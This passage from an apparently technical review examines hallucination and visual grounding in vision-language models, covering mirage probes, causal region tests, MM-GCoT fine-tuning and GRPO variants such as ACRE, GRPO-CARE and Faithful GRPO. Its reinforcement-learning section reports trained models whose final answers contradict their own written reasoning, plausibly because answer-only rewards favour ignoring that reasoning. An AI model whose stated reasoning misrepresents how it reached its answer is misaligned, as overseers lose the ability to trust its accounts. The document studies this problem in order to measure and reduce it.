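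They then asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious things first. It invented objects much earlier in the caption, and the Prelim Attention Score fell to near chance. This also complicates the explanation that models rely less on the image as the caption goes on. Models usually describe large, obvious objects first, so some late errors may occur because the remaining objects are hard to make out.

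Some other detectors did better. One, which checks whether the image vectors alone predict the object, fell to chance or below with the blank image, as it should. Combining all seven detectors with position worked better than using position alone, so the internal signals contain some information that position does not.

### Mirage Probes

A model that invents an image when it has none might do something similar when an image is present. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for this in Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They ran each question with and without its image and labelled the response given with the image:

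- It is "mirage-like" if both runs give the same answer in similar words (a word-overlap similarity above 0.7).
- It is "non-mirage-like" if the run without the image expresses uncertainty or says the question can't be answered.
- Anything else is ambiguous, and the team left it out.

They had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times, and looked for cases where some wordings led to mirage-like responses and others did not. This gave them pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but opposite labels. The table shows the percentage of labels that probes trained on these pairs predicted correctly. Guessing would score 50%. The word-based classifier uses only the text of the response.

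| Model and benchmark | Word-based classifier | Probe | Probe on the difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 61.9 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 57.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 66.7 | 68.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 59.1 | 72.0 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 54.8 | 57.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 45.5 | 57.2 | 76.2 |

The ordinary probes beat the word-based classifier, but often only slightly. The much higher scores in the last column are misleading. That probe uses the difference in the model's internal activity between the runs with and without the image, and the run without the image also helped determine the label. If one response describes an X-ray and the other says there is no X-ray, the model's internal activity will differ between the two runs for that reason alone.

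The labels are also uncertain, because a model that gives the same answer with and without the image may still have used the image when it had one. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the labels as a proxy and their evidence as correlational. The 32B model's lower probe scores don't show that it produces fewer mirages, and the two models come from different developers.

They suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text, and in the other, it represents a false image internally. For the first kind, they measured how the question alone changed Ovis2.5-2B's probability of the correct answer, compared with the prompt "What is the answer?" On average, the probability rose about 3.3-fold on MMMU-Pro but fell by about a third on VQA-RAD. Text patterns therefore seem a poor explanation for the VQA-RAD mirages, but this is not direct evidence of an internal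 false image. VQA-RAD also has many yes/no questions, on which two runs can easily agree by chance.

### Testing whether a region caused the answer

Answer-grounding consistency compares two outputs, so it cannot show which region led to the answer. Identifying that region requires an intervention, such as the removal test that Reich and colleagues applied to older models.

In *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, Jojic and Li (2026) define visual evidence as the image regions that, when altered, change a model's answer probabilities. *Where To Look?* (2026) measures how much each image token causally contributes to a model's output, then checks whether the important tokens lie inside the annotated box. Both approaches can identify a region that affects the answer even if the model never outputs a box.

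Such tests need a control, because any damage to an image can change an answer. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), hiding the regions that a model's visual grounding component attended to cut accuracy on V\* from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%. Attention was a good indicator of which regions that model used, but this is not true of every model. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested heatmaps from medical models by comparing them with annotated regions and by covering each X-ray one patch at a time, which took 256 runs per case. Every multimodal model failed at least one of the paper's three tests, while ordinary X-ray classifiers passed all three.

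There is little causal evidence on model size. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports grounding scores from 54.6% to 65.4% for models that all have about 7 billion parameters, so size cannot explain that variation. Covering parts of the image could help explain why Qwen2.5-VL-72B often answers correctly on MM-GCoT but draws the wrong box. If covering the correct object changed the model's answer and covering the box it drew did not, the model probably used the right region and misreported its location. If neither changed the answer, it may have guessed from the rest of the scene.

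## Supervised training on grounded reasoning steps

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model's answers and bounding boxes agree more often by training it to reproduce worked solutions in which they agree. Wu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on the MM-GCoT examples, and its answer-grounding consistency rose by nearly 50 percentage points, mostly because its boxes improved. Studies that measure hallucination without asking the model for boxes report smaller and less regular gains.

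### A worked solution

The paper plate from the earlier example belongs to a question about the colour of a plate in a woman's hand. The woman is beside a man, and the solution locates all three in turn:

| Step | Object | Box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The man sitting at the table | [0.002, 0.043, 0.432, 0.952] |
| 2 | The woman beside the man | [0.452, 0.069, 0.540, 0.859] |
| 3 | The white paper plate | [0.530, 0.523, 0.268, 0.173] |

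The final answer is "White". Wu and colleagues call this a grounded chain of thought. They write the probability of a solution as a product over its steps:

P(solution) = Π P(text and box of step t | image, question, earlier steps and boxes)

Training raises this probability for each example. The model writes coordinates as ordinary text, so training treats a wrong digit much like a wrong word. Writing 0.529 instead of 0.530 for the plate's left edge gets two digits wrong but barely moves the box, while writing 0.930 gets only one digit wrong but makes the box miss the plate. The procedure also doesn't check that the answer depends on the box.

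In this example it could hardly do so, because the word "white" appears in the third step before the plate's position. The solution to the earlier figurine question uses the opposite order. The word "yellow" doesn't appear in its steps, so the answer comes after all the boxes. The training set therefore mixes the two orders that the original models were tested on separately.

### Results on MM-GCoT

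Wu and colleagues replaced some of LLaVA-1.5's usual instruction examples with an equal number from MM-GCoT, then repeated LLaVA's standard training from the start. The usual set has more than 600,000 examples and the MM-GCoT training set about 23,000, so the swap changed less than 4% of the data. The table shows averages over the three splits, in percent, with answer-first prompting for the original models.

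| Model | Answers | Boxes | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 70.0 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on MM-GCoT | 74.5 | 63.3 | 58.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, original | 70.6 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, trained on MM-GCoT | 76.4 | 67.1 | 61.8 |

The gains in answer accuracy, 4.5 and 5.8 points, are slightly larger than the sampling error of about 4 points. The gains in consistency are much larger than both the sampling error and the effect of model size. The trained 7B model is 45 points more consistent than the original 13B model, while the trained 13B model is only 3.7 points more consistent than the trained 7B model, a difference that could be due to chance.

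The paper's text reports consistency gains of 55.7 points for the 7B model and 61.2 for the 13B, but its table gives 48.0 and 48.7. Using the grounding-first scores as the baseline gives 52.8 and 50.0, so the choice of baseline doesn't explain the mismatch.

### Where the gain came from

Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better visual understanding and much less to grounding skill. They argue that the 13B model's grounding performance rose by only 2.2%, but their table shows its box accuracy rising from 12.7% to 67.1%, which undercuts the argument.

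The joint share, calculated from the published figures as before, shows how much the connection between answers and boxes changed. All figures are percentages of questions.

| Model and split | Both right, original | Expected by chance | Both right, trained | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Attribute | 6.3 | 6.3 | 50.1 | 48.6 |
| 7B, Judgement | 9.7 | 9.3 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| 7B, Object | 6.1 | 5.3 | 47.1 | 38.4 |
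| 13B, Attribute | 7.2 | 8.4 | 52.3 | 50.6 |
| 13B, Judgement | 13.1 | 12.2 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| 13B, Object | 8.8 | 6.8 | 46.5 | 39.0 |

On Attribute and Judgement questions, the trained models get both the answer and the box right about as often as they would if the two were unrelated. If that were also true of Object questions, average consistency would still have reached about 52% for the 7B model and 56% for the 13B model. Higher accuracy on the two tasks therefore accounts for nearly nine tenths of the rise in consistency, and almost all of that comes from box accuracy.

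The Object split does show a link between correct boxes and correct answers. The trained 7B model names the object correctly 76% of the time when its box is right and 40% when the box is wrong. Training may not have created this link, though. The original models drew only 30 and 38 correct boxes on this split, too few to measure the link well. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Wu and colleagues did not train, shows nearly the same pattern (71% and 35%). The answer could also determine the box, rather than the reverse. In the published Object example, the last step names a white tag before locating it, and "tag" is the answer.

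### What else training could have taught

A mismatch of box formats may explain some of the original LLaVA models' low box scores. Their usual training data already contain some boxes. Wang and colleagues, who built TreeBench, say a later version of LLaVA writes each box as two opposite corners, while MM-GCoT uses one corner, a width and a height. If nobody converted the original models' boxes, training would have raised the score just by teaching the models the expected format. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their own training data by converting every box to the format of the model they trained.

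Box format is unlikely to fully explain LLaVA-1.5's poor results. In *VoCoT*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) report that LLaVA-1.5-7B located only 6.7% of the objects in CLEVR-Ref, a test with complicated descriptions of coloured shapes. Their own model writes boxes as corner coordinates, so their scorer should have accepted that format. LLaVA-1.5 was probably poor at placing boxes, but how poor is uncertain.

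The training and test questions also both come from Visual Genome, through the same graphs and templates, and Wu and colleagues do not mention keeping the training and test photographs separate. A model could learn which answers the templates tend to produce and how to word them for the text match. That might be enough to raise answer accuracy by five points without changing how the model uses an image.

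A fairer comparison would train a second copy of LLaVA on the same questions with only the answers. *Towards Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, a 2025 study of aerial and satellite images, includes this control. Training on answers alone significantly improved on the original model, and adding written reasoning with boxes marking locations in the image gave a substantial further gain. So reasoning steps can help more than training on the questions and answers alone, at least for those images. But this comparison adds the reasoning and the boxes together, so it can't separate their effects.

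In *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026), most of the gain in finding described objects came from simple locating examples. Adding grounded reasoning mainly sharpened the outlines the model drew around those objects. If the same holds for LLaVA, Wu and colleagues might have got most of their box accuracy from 23,000 plain examples of descriptions and boxes.

### Grounding data and free captions

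MM-GCoT tests the same box drawing that the training teaches. A stricter test is whether the model also makes fewer false statements when it isn't asked for a box. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) ran this test in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, using models built with Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They also built a second Vicuna version whose connecting module uses learned queries, like a Q-Former.

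Each model had a basic version that learned from captions and yes/no questions. Other versions added one or both of two grounding tasks:

- 640,000 examples of matching a description to a box, in both directions
- 150,000 captions with a box after each object

The team then asked the models for ordinary captions of photographs from MSCOCO and Objects365. Objects365 has 365 object types and was not in the training data. The team adapted CHAIR to this larger set of objects by matching phrases with similar meanings. The table shows the percentage of mentioned objects that were invented (CHAIR_i) on Objects365, and how well the models with both tasks located objects on RefCOCO.

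| Language model | Invented objects, no grounding data | Invented objects, both tasks | Correct boxes, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 14.5 | 12.5 | 71.5 |
| Phi-3 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 73.3 |
| Vicuna | 12.4 | 12.6 | 73.7 |
| Vicuna, learned queries | 15.8 | 16.7 | 42.2 |

Geigle and colleagues conclude that grounding data has little to no effect on hallucination. The results for three of the four models fit that conclusion, but Llama-3's invented share fell by two points, about twice the sampling error. Its captions also mentioned slightly more of the real objects, so shorter or vaguer captions don't explain the fall. On the MSCOCO photographs, the invented share was already below 5% for every basic model and changed by less than half a point.

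Llama-3's POPE results are less clearly an improvement. On object types absent from MSCOCO, grounding data raised its accuracy on adversarial questions from 58.2% to 61.3% but lowered it on random ones from 78.5% to 67.6%. Questions about objects that are present should be equally hard in both sets. A model that had simply become less likely to answer "yes" would show this pattern, because it would correctly reject more of the plausible but absent objects and miss more of the present ones.

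Geigle and colleagues also asked the trained models to include bounding boxes in their captions. On Objects365, this lowered the share of invented objects by about one percentage point on average, but the captions also mentioned fewer objects. On MSCOCO, it made almost no difference overall. Requiring boxes doesn't necessarily stop a model from naming things that aren't there, since it can write boxes for those too. In one caption, the Vicuna model invented a woman and drew a box for her. In another, it boxed a rhinoceros accurately but called it an elephant.

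These results do not contradict the MM-GCoT experiment, because Geigle and colleagues taught models to locate objects but not to answer questions through a series of located steps, and their captions were only about ten words long. They also trained on less data than many other teams, and say that an effect might appear with more. Still, their models learned to draw boxes well without a reliable drop in hallucination, so a large gain in box accuracy is poor evidence that a model hallucinates less in general.

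### A separate grounding module

*PostAlign* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports clearer gains from a different design. Its versions of LLaVA-1.5 produce a special location token instead of writing coordinates as text, and a separate module uses that token's internal vector to draw an outline and a box. The module builds on SAM, the encoder trained to outline objects. Training penalises a box more the farther it is from the correct one and the less it overlaps with it. The model also learns to produce a rejection token instead of a location token when the object in the question is missing from the image.

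On POPE's adversarial questions, the 7B baseline scored 78.2%. Training it to write boxes as text, both alone and within captions, raised the score to 80.6%, and the full module raised it to 82.3%. The corresponding scores for the 13B model were 79.2%, 81.7% and 85.6%, so the larger model gained more from the module.

POPE cannot show how much of this came from locating objects. Half its questions concern absent objects, which are what the rejection token is trained to handle, and the POPE comparison has no version with the module but without rejection. The team's HaloQuest results include that version. HaloQuest has questions with false premises (such as the breed of a dog that isn't in the picture), questions that the image cannot settle, and questions that are hard to answer by looking. The table shows the percentage of the 7B model's answers that people judged correct.

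| Training | False premise | Not enough information | Hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grounding module | 2.0 | 2.5 | 23.5 |
| Outlines and boxes | 9.9 | 9.9 | 33.9 |
| Outlines, boxes and rejection | 33.2 | 31.4 | 38.3 |

Rejection accounts for about three quarters of the gain on the first two kinds of question. On the third kind, where locating the evidence should matter most, outlines and boxes account for about 10 of the 15 points. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did not test rejection without the module, so a model might have learned to refuse false premises just as well from text examples.

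The results also differ from Geigle and colleagues' because the measures differ. Questions in POPE and HaloQuest name an object or imply that it exists, which gives the model a specific object to look for. When the model generates a caption freely, nothing prompts it to check for an object before naming it. Training on searches for named objects should therefore help more on POPE and HaloQuest than on free captions.

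### Removing the boxes from the steps

Li, Luo and colleagues ran the ablation that the MM-GCoT experiment lacks. They trained a 7B model, VolCano, on 80,000 located solutions, 72,000 of them from GQA. In the full format, each object in a step has a name, a box and the image vectors for the patches inside that box, so the model receives that part of the image again before it continues. They also trained versions with only the names, and with names and boxes but no repeated vectors.

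| Format of the steps | POPE, adversarial (%) | CLEVR (%) | Invented objects, AMBER (%) | Real objects covered, AMBER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 84.6 | 49.6 | 5.5 | 49.3 |
| Names and boxes | 85.5 | 54.4 | 4.3 | 47.8 |
| Names, boxes and image vectors | 86.5 | 56.2 | 4.6 | 51.0 |

Bounding boxes made the clearest difference on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with many similar shapes. Its questions identify an object by its relation to others, such as a purple object behind a sphere in front of a cylinder. Coordinates let a model keep track of the right sphere, while words alone may not. On POPE, the gain from boxes alone is within sampling error.

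Boxes also reduced the share of invented objects in AMBER descriptions, but the descriptions covered slightly fewer real objects. The full format is more convincing because it did better than names alone on both measures. The choice of training data could have an even larger effect on the share of invented objects. A version trained only on the GQA solutions invented 1.8% of the objects it mentioned, but it covered only 33.7% of the real ones.

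In a further test, VolCano did not always make good use of its own reasoning steps. It was right 67.2% of the time on VSR, a set of statements about spatial relations. When Li, Luo and colleagues gave its written steps to GPT-4 without the image or the coordinates, GPT-4 was right 73.8% of the time. The steps evidently contained useful information that VolCano failed to use in its final answers, a problem that better grounding would not fix.

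### When the answer depends on the box

A wrong box need not affect the answer in the MM-GCoT format, but it usually does in VisCoT, the model that Shao, Zong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Visual CoT*. VisCoT first outputs a box around the region relevant to the question. A program crops that region from the photograph, and the model answers using both the crop and the original. Its training data included 438,000 questions with annotated boxes.

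Because the box determines the crop, the team could change the box and see how this affected the answers. ChatGPT scored each answer from 0 to 1.

| Box | Average of 12 datasets | GQA | Scanned receipts | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No box or crop | 0.443 | 0.600 | 0.044 | 0.534 |
| Random | 0.453 | 0.477 | 0.146 | 0.683 |
| Centre of the image | 0.490 | 0.547 | 0.205 | 0.609 |
| Model's own | 0.550 | 0.616 | 0.341 | 0.556 |
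| Annotated | 0.752 | 0.796 | 0.633 | 0.577 |

This is good evidence that the region matters to the answer, but the benefit is mostly in pictures of text, where a crop makes small print legible. The model's own boxes added less than 0.02 on GQA. On the bird photographs, random boxes beat the annotated ones, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Accuracy with the annotated boxes also overstates what perfect grounding could achieve. For documents, the team used text recognition to find the words that match the answer and drew the box around them. Such a box shows the model where to look and also removes most of the wrong answers from view. On a different test, V\*, a more recent model trained with rewards is nearly as accurate with its own boxes as with annotated ones. *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026) reports 93.2% accuracy with the model's own boxes and 93.7% with the annotated ones.

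During training, VisCoT always received the crop from the annotated box, so its training included none of its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues tried to address this by inserting a random wrong box, followed by a remark that the box seemed wrong, into 4,700 of the 35,000 solutions in their supervised set. A random box is probably easier to reject than the wrong box Qwen2.5-VL-72B produced on MM-GCoT, which contained something the same colour as the target.

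Even a crop may matter less than it seems. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 solutions in which a model writes code to crop an image. One version received the crops, while the other received a fixed line of text saying that the image had been skipped. The version without crops averaged 71.2% across six benchmarks, compared with 69.8% for the version with them.

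The team concludes that the useful signal is the text written before the crop, including the coordinates and the reason for choosing them. Their smaller experiments, with 9,500 solutions, support this less clearly. Across three benchmarks, training on the full text gave 73.1%, reasoning without coordinates 66.3% and coordinates without reasoning 61.8%. But a version trained with neither scored 71.6%, which the team attributes to the original model's ability to answer directly. Without any of this training, that model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged about 73.9% on the six benchmarks when it answered directly, better than both versions trained on 65,000 solutions.

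Written steps can also give away the answer. Shao, Yang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash 1,000 training questions in different forms. It answered 51.2% correctly from the question alone, 73.5% with the image, and 73.1% with the reasoning and cropping code but no image. They found that the code rarely contained the answer, but they don't report checking the reasoning. If a step mentioned a "white paper plate", for example, a model could easily guess the plate's colour without the photograph or the box.

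### Transfer beyond the training format

Wu and colleagues say that their trained model generalises to ordinary visual questions and to locating described objects. They support this with selected examples and give no scores on other benchmarks. The examples show that the model can use the format on new tasks, but they don't show how often it is right or whether replacing part of LLaVA's usual data made it worse at anything.

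In the PostAlign experiments, training the 7B baseline to write boxes as text lowered its score on MMBench, a general test, from 62.2% to 59.2%, and its score on VQAv2 from 77.4% to 75.9%. The version with the separate module improved on both.

VoCoT has the best evidence for transfer. Li, Luo and colleagues compared VolCano with a version trained without the 80,000 located solutions, on tasks that those solutions did not cover:

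| Test | Without located solutions | With located solutions |
|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 45.1 | 48.9 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 4.6 | 10.6 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| MMMU (academic subjects) | 29.3 | 33.3 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 27.8 | 27.9 |

Scores rose on all five tests, but barely on charts and mathematics, and the model still failed about nine in ten document questions. VolCano also had more training examples than the other version and reasoned in steps, while the other answered directly. The comparison of step formats, which would isolate the effect of the boxes, does not include any of these tests.

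## Reinforcement learning with rewards for grounding and consistency

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own solutions instead of copying worked examples, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often score only the final answer and its format, and models trained this way frequently give answers that contradict their own reasoning. Rewarding agreement between the reasoning and the answer removes most of these contradictions. There is much less evidence that this reward reduces visual hallucination.

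### How GRPO works

Most of this research uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. Sample several responses to the same question, each with written reasoning and a final answer.
2. Give each response a reward, usually for a correct answer in the required format.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
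4. Make every token in responses with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in responses with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model gives five responses to a question about how many giraffes are in a photograph, and two are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. The right responses have an advantage of 1.22 and the wrong ones −0.82. If all five were right or all five were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. A cap limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Many versions also add a KL penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

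GRPO gives the reasoning and the answer the same advantage, even if one is right and the other wrong. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of three giraffes, where the model's reasoning claims that there are two but its final answer is three. GRPO would reward the false claim along with the right answer. It would also penalise sound reasoning that preceded a wrong answer.

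### Answers that contradict the reasoning

Three studies trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used a judge model to check whether each answer followed from the reasoning before it. This check does not test whether the reasoning is true of the image. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, used mathematics questions with images (MathVista) and questions about videos (MMVU). Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, used first-person videos and asked what the person would do next. Kancheti and colleagues used seven sets of spatial questions, mostly about photographs. The table shows the percentage of responses in which the answer followed from the reasoning.

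| Study and test | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, MathVista | 85.2 | 81.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, MMVU | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| Kancheti and colleagues, seven spatial tests | 92.6 | 73.9 |
| Chen, Ge and colleagues, next action | not reported | 57.9 |

The spatial tests give the strongest evidence that training causes the problem. Over 1,000 training steps, accuracy rose from 57.7% to about 65%, while the share of contradictory responses rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. Huang and colleagues found much smaller falls. They also had people check 50 responses per test, but the change was only three responses on MathVista and two on MMVU.

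One possible reason is that a model can earn more reward by ignoring its reasoning. Before any training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 64.2% of the spatial questions correctly when it answered directly, but only 59.7% when told to reason first. A model that wrote the required reasoning and then gave its direct answer would be right more often, and a reward based only on the answer would encourage this.

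But the reasoning is sometimes more accurate than the answer. Huang and colleagues tested Video-R1-7B, another model trained with GRPO, on MMVU. In 18.4% of its responses, correct reasoning led to a wrong answer, and in 2.5%, flawed reasoning came with a right one. The model answered 62.9% of questions correctly. If it had always followed its reasoning, it would have scored about 79%.

### Rewarding answers that follow from the reasoning

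The method that Huang and colleagues propose, ACRE, tests each response by shuffling the multiple-choice options. The model receives its own reasoning again, with the options in a new order, and gives a second answer. The response then earns an extra reward:

- 1 if both answers are right
- 0.9 if only one is right
- 0.3 if both are the same wrong answer
- 0 otherwise

Training used 9,200 questions, half about videos and half about images, and the baseline was plain GRPO on the same data. Agreement between reasoning and answer rose to 87.5% on MathVista and 82.8% on MMVU, slightly above the levels before GRPO. Average accuracy was 63.7% on three video tests, compared with 61.5% for plain GRPO, and 59.8% on two mathematics tests, compared with 58.3%.

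ACRE may improve accuracy mainly by giving credit to sound reasoning when the first answer is wrong, rather than by rewarding agreement. On MMVU, accuracy was 60.8% with plain GRPO and 65.6% with ACRE. It was still 64.5% when the second reward was raised from 0.9 to 1, so that two right answers earned no more extra reward than one.

Shuffling the answer options also serves as a second test of consistency, and plain GRPO did improve the results on this one. The share of MMVU answers that stayed the same after shuffling rose from 31.4% to 49.8% with GRPO, and reached 74.6% with ACRE. On another video test, the model kept its answer only 5.9% of the time before GRPO, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its reasoning often ended with a letter, such as "(C)", and the model probably repeated that letter after the option behind it had changed. The test therefore penalises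 reasoning that names a letter, even if the reasoning is otherwise sound.

GRPO-CARE uses a second, slowly updated copy of the model to estimate how strongly the reasoning supports the answer. For each correct response, this reference model receives the video, the question and the reasoning, and assigns a probability to the answer. The response earns a bonus of 0.5 if this probability, capped at 0.95, is no more than 0.01 below the average for the group's correct responses. For example, if three correct responses have probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.40, the average after the cap is 0.75, so the first two earn the bonus and the third does not. Because the reference model also receives the video, it could assign a high probability to an answer without using the reasoning. Comparing responses to the same question partly corrects for this.

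Chen, Ge and colleagues trained on 6,000 questions and removed the KL penalty, which they believe restricts the long reasoning text more than the short answer. The table shows the results in percent. The hardest questions involve new places and new kinds of activity.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar settings | Accuracy, hardest questions | Answer follows from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.3 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
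| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.4 | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0 | 53.4 | 82.4 |

Removing the penalty accounts for about half of the gain in consistency and more than two thirds of the gain in accuracy on the hardest questions. Neither the ACRE study nor the GRPO-CARE study tested for hallucination separately.

### Consistency and grounding as constraints

Kancheti and colleagues also reward reasoning that is true of the image. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 45,000 worked solutions with boxes, generated by the 72B model, and then trained it on about 49,000 questions. Besides the usual reward, each response gets up to three scores:

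- **Consistency** is 1 if a judge that reads only the text finds that the answer follows from the reasoning, and 0 if not.
- **Semantic grounding** is the share of sentences about the image that a multimodal judge considers correct.
- **Spatial grounding** compares the boxes in the reasoning with annotated boxes, for the questions that have them.

To compare the boxes, a program pairs each predicted box with at most one annotated box, choosing the pairs that give the highest total score. This procedure is called Hungarian matching. The score for a pair is complete IoU, which starts from ordinary IoU and subtracts penalties for the distance between the boxes' centres and for a difference in shape. The earlier banana box, 20 pixels too far to the right, has an ordinary IoU of 0.67 and a complete IoU of 0.65. When boxes don't overlap at all, ordinary IoU is always zero, but complete IoU is still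 better for a near miss than for a distant one. The spatial score is:

spatial grounding = sum of the pair scores / the larger of the two box counts

If a model draws three boxes where the annotators drew two, and the two matched pairs score 0.8 and 0.6, its spatial grounding score is (0.8 + 0.6) / 3, or 0.47. The unmatched third box lowers the score, which discourages a model from boxing everything in the picture.

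Faithful GRPO treats the three scores as constraints with minimum averages of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.7. It normalises each score separately within the group, then adds it to the advantage for the answer with an adjustable weight:

total advantage = answer advantage + w₁ × consistency + w₂ × semantic grounding + w₃ × spatial grounding

After each batch, the weight on a reward changes by 0.05 times the amount by which the reward's average falls short of its target. The target for consistency is 0.95, so an average of 0.75 raises its weight by 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.01, and an average above 0.95 lowers it. The rewards are normalised separately because the box scores in a group may differ by only a few hundredths, which would otherwise have little effect beside an answer reward of 0 or 1. Consistency and semantic grounding are rewarded only when the answer is right.

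| Training | Answer accuracy (%) | Answer contradicts reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 65.2 | 26.1 |
| Consistency and box scores added to the reward | 65.0 | 4.2 |
| Consistency and box scores multiplied into the reward | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| Consistency constraint only | 66.2 | 0.5 |
| All constraints, fixed weights | 66.3 | 1.1 |
| All constraints, adjustable weights | 67.2 | 1.7 |

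The paper's abstract gives the starting rate as 24.5%, but its results consistently give 26.1%. Simply adding the scores to the reward removed most of the contradictions. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, although Kancheti and colleagues argue that this approach sacrificed accuracy. Even the full method's two-point gain is about the size of the sampling error, and more than half of that gain comes from MindCube, one of the seven tests.

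The share of correct statements about the image in the model's reasoning also rose, from 72.7% to 86.0%. This is close to a direct measure of hallucination in the reasoning, though the study includes no separate hallucination benchmark. The judge accepts sentences that restate a correct observation, so repetition could raise the score without better perception. The trained model does repeat itself, and in one response it reports three giraffes in every step. The judge used for testing, GPT-5.4, differs from the one used in training, but the paper's near-perfect agreement figure (0.997) is for a third judge, which only marks final answers.

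The same tests show that rewarding accurate boxes doesn't make answers follow from the reasoning. TreeVGR, trained with a reward for box overlap, made correct statements 81.9% of the time, but 26.0% of its answers contradicted its reasoning. For ViGoRL, which attaches image coordinates to every reasoning step, the contradiction rate was 16.2%.

### Finding useful regions without annotated boxes

GRIT, another model that writes boxes in its reasoning, is rewarded for grounding on counting questions. TreeVGR extends such rewards to a wider range of questions, but its training needs annotated boxes. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this requirement in *Ground-R1*. Their model writes a box, receives an enlarged crop of that region and then answers. During training, the model samples four boxes per question and two answers per box. The rewards cover only the format and the answer,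 so the model is not rewarded directly for a box's position, but a useful crop makes a right answer more likely.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained on 8,000 questions from the VisCoT data, with the annotated boxes removed. The table compares this training method with others used on the same model. The VisCoT column shows the average over 12 datasets.

| Training | VisCoT test | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 83.6 |
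| Supervised, answers only | 74.5 | 87.6 |
| Supervised, boxes then answers | 69.9 | 84.3 |
| Reinforcement, answers only | 78.0 | 88.4 |
| Reinforcement, boxes then answers (Ground-R1) | 81.7 | 89.5 |
| Ground-R1 with a reward for accurate boxes | 82.0 | 88.6 |

A reward for accurate boxes made almost no difference to answers. Boxes also improved during training without this reward, and the model's accuracy on RefCOCO rose from 90.0% to 92.9%. The study doesn't measure whether correct answers came with correct boxes, so it provides no evidence about answer-grounding consistency.

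Ground-R1's score rose by 5.9 points on POPE, a hallucination benchmark. Reinforcement learning without boxes accounts for 4.8 of those points, and the remaining 1.1 are close to sampling error.

It is also unclear how much the crops contributed to the VisCoT gain. In the original VisCoT experiments, crops helped most with pictures of text and little with birds. Ground-R1's score instead rose by only 0.4 points on documents and 1.0 on scanned receipts, but by 32.9 on birds. Practice with the questions may explain more of that gain than better use of image regions.

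### When boxes help and when they cost accuracy

A model trained to reason with bounding boxes can often answer better without writing them. *iVGR* tested this on DeepEyes, which crops the image, and TreeVGR, which only writes coordinates. Changing the prompt was enough to make both models reason in plain text. The table shows scores in percent.

| Test | DeepEyes, crops | DeepEyes, text only | TreeVGR, boxes | TreeVGR, text only |
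|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* (small details) | 82.7 | 81.7 | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| HR8K (very high resolution) | 72.6 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 74.7 |
| CV-Bench-3D (depth and distance) | 77.3 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| POPE | 87.7 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Average of eight tests | 74.1 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.7 |

The two ways of reasoning performed about equally well on small details. Crops and boxes hurt performance the most on questions about depth and distance, where the answer may depend on the whole scene.

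The quality of the crop matters too. When the researchers grouped HR8K questions by how well the model's box overlapped the target, DeepEyes did better with crops than without them if the IoU was above 0.5, and worse if the crop was poor. Good boxes are hard to produce on such large images. A model the same team trained to write boxes averaged an IoU of only 27% on HR8K. TreeVGR did worse with boxes at every level of overlap, perhaps because its boxes give it no new view of the image.

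The miscounted computers and the misread hazard label described earlier fit this account. In plain text, the model listed the computers along the table, counted them correctly, and read the hazard numbers correctly.

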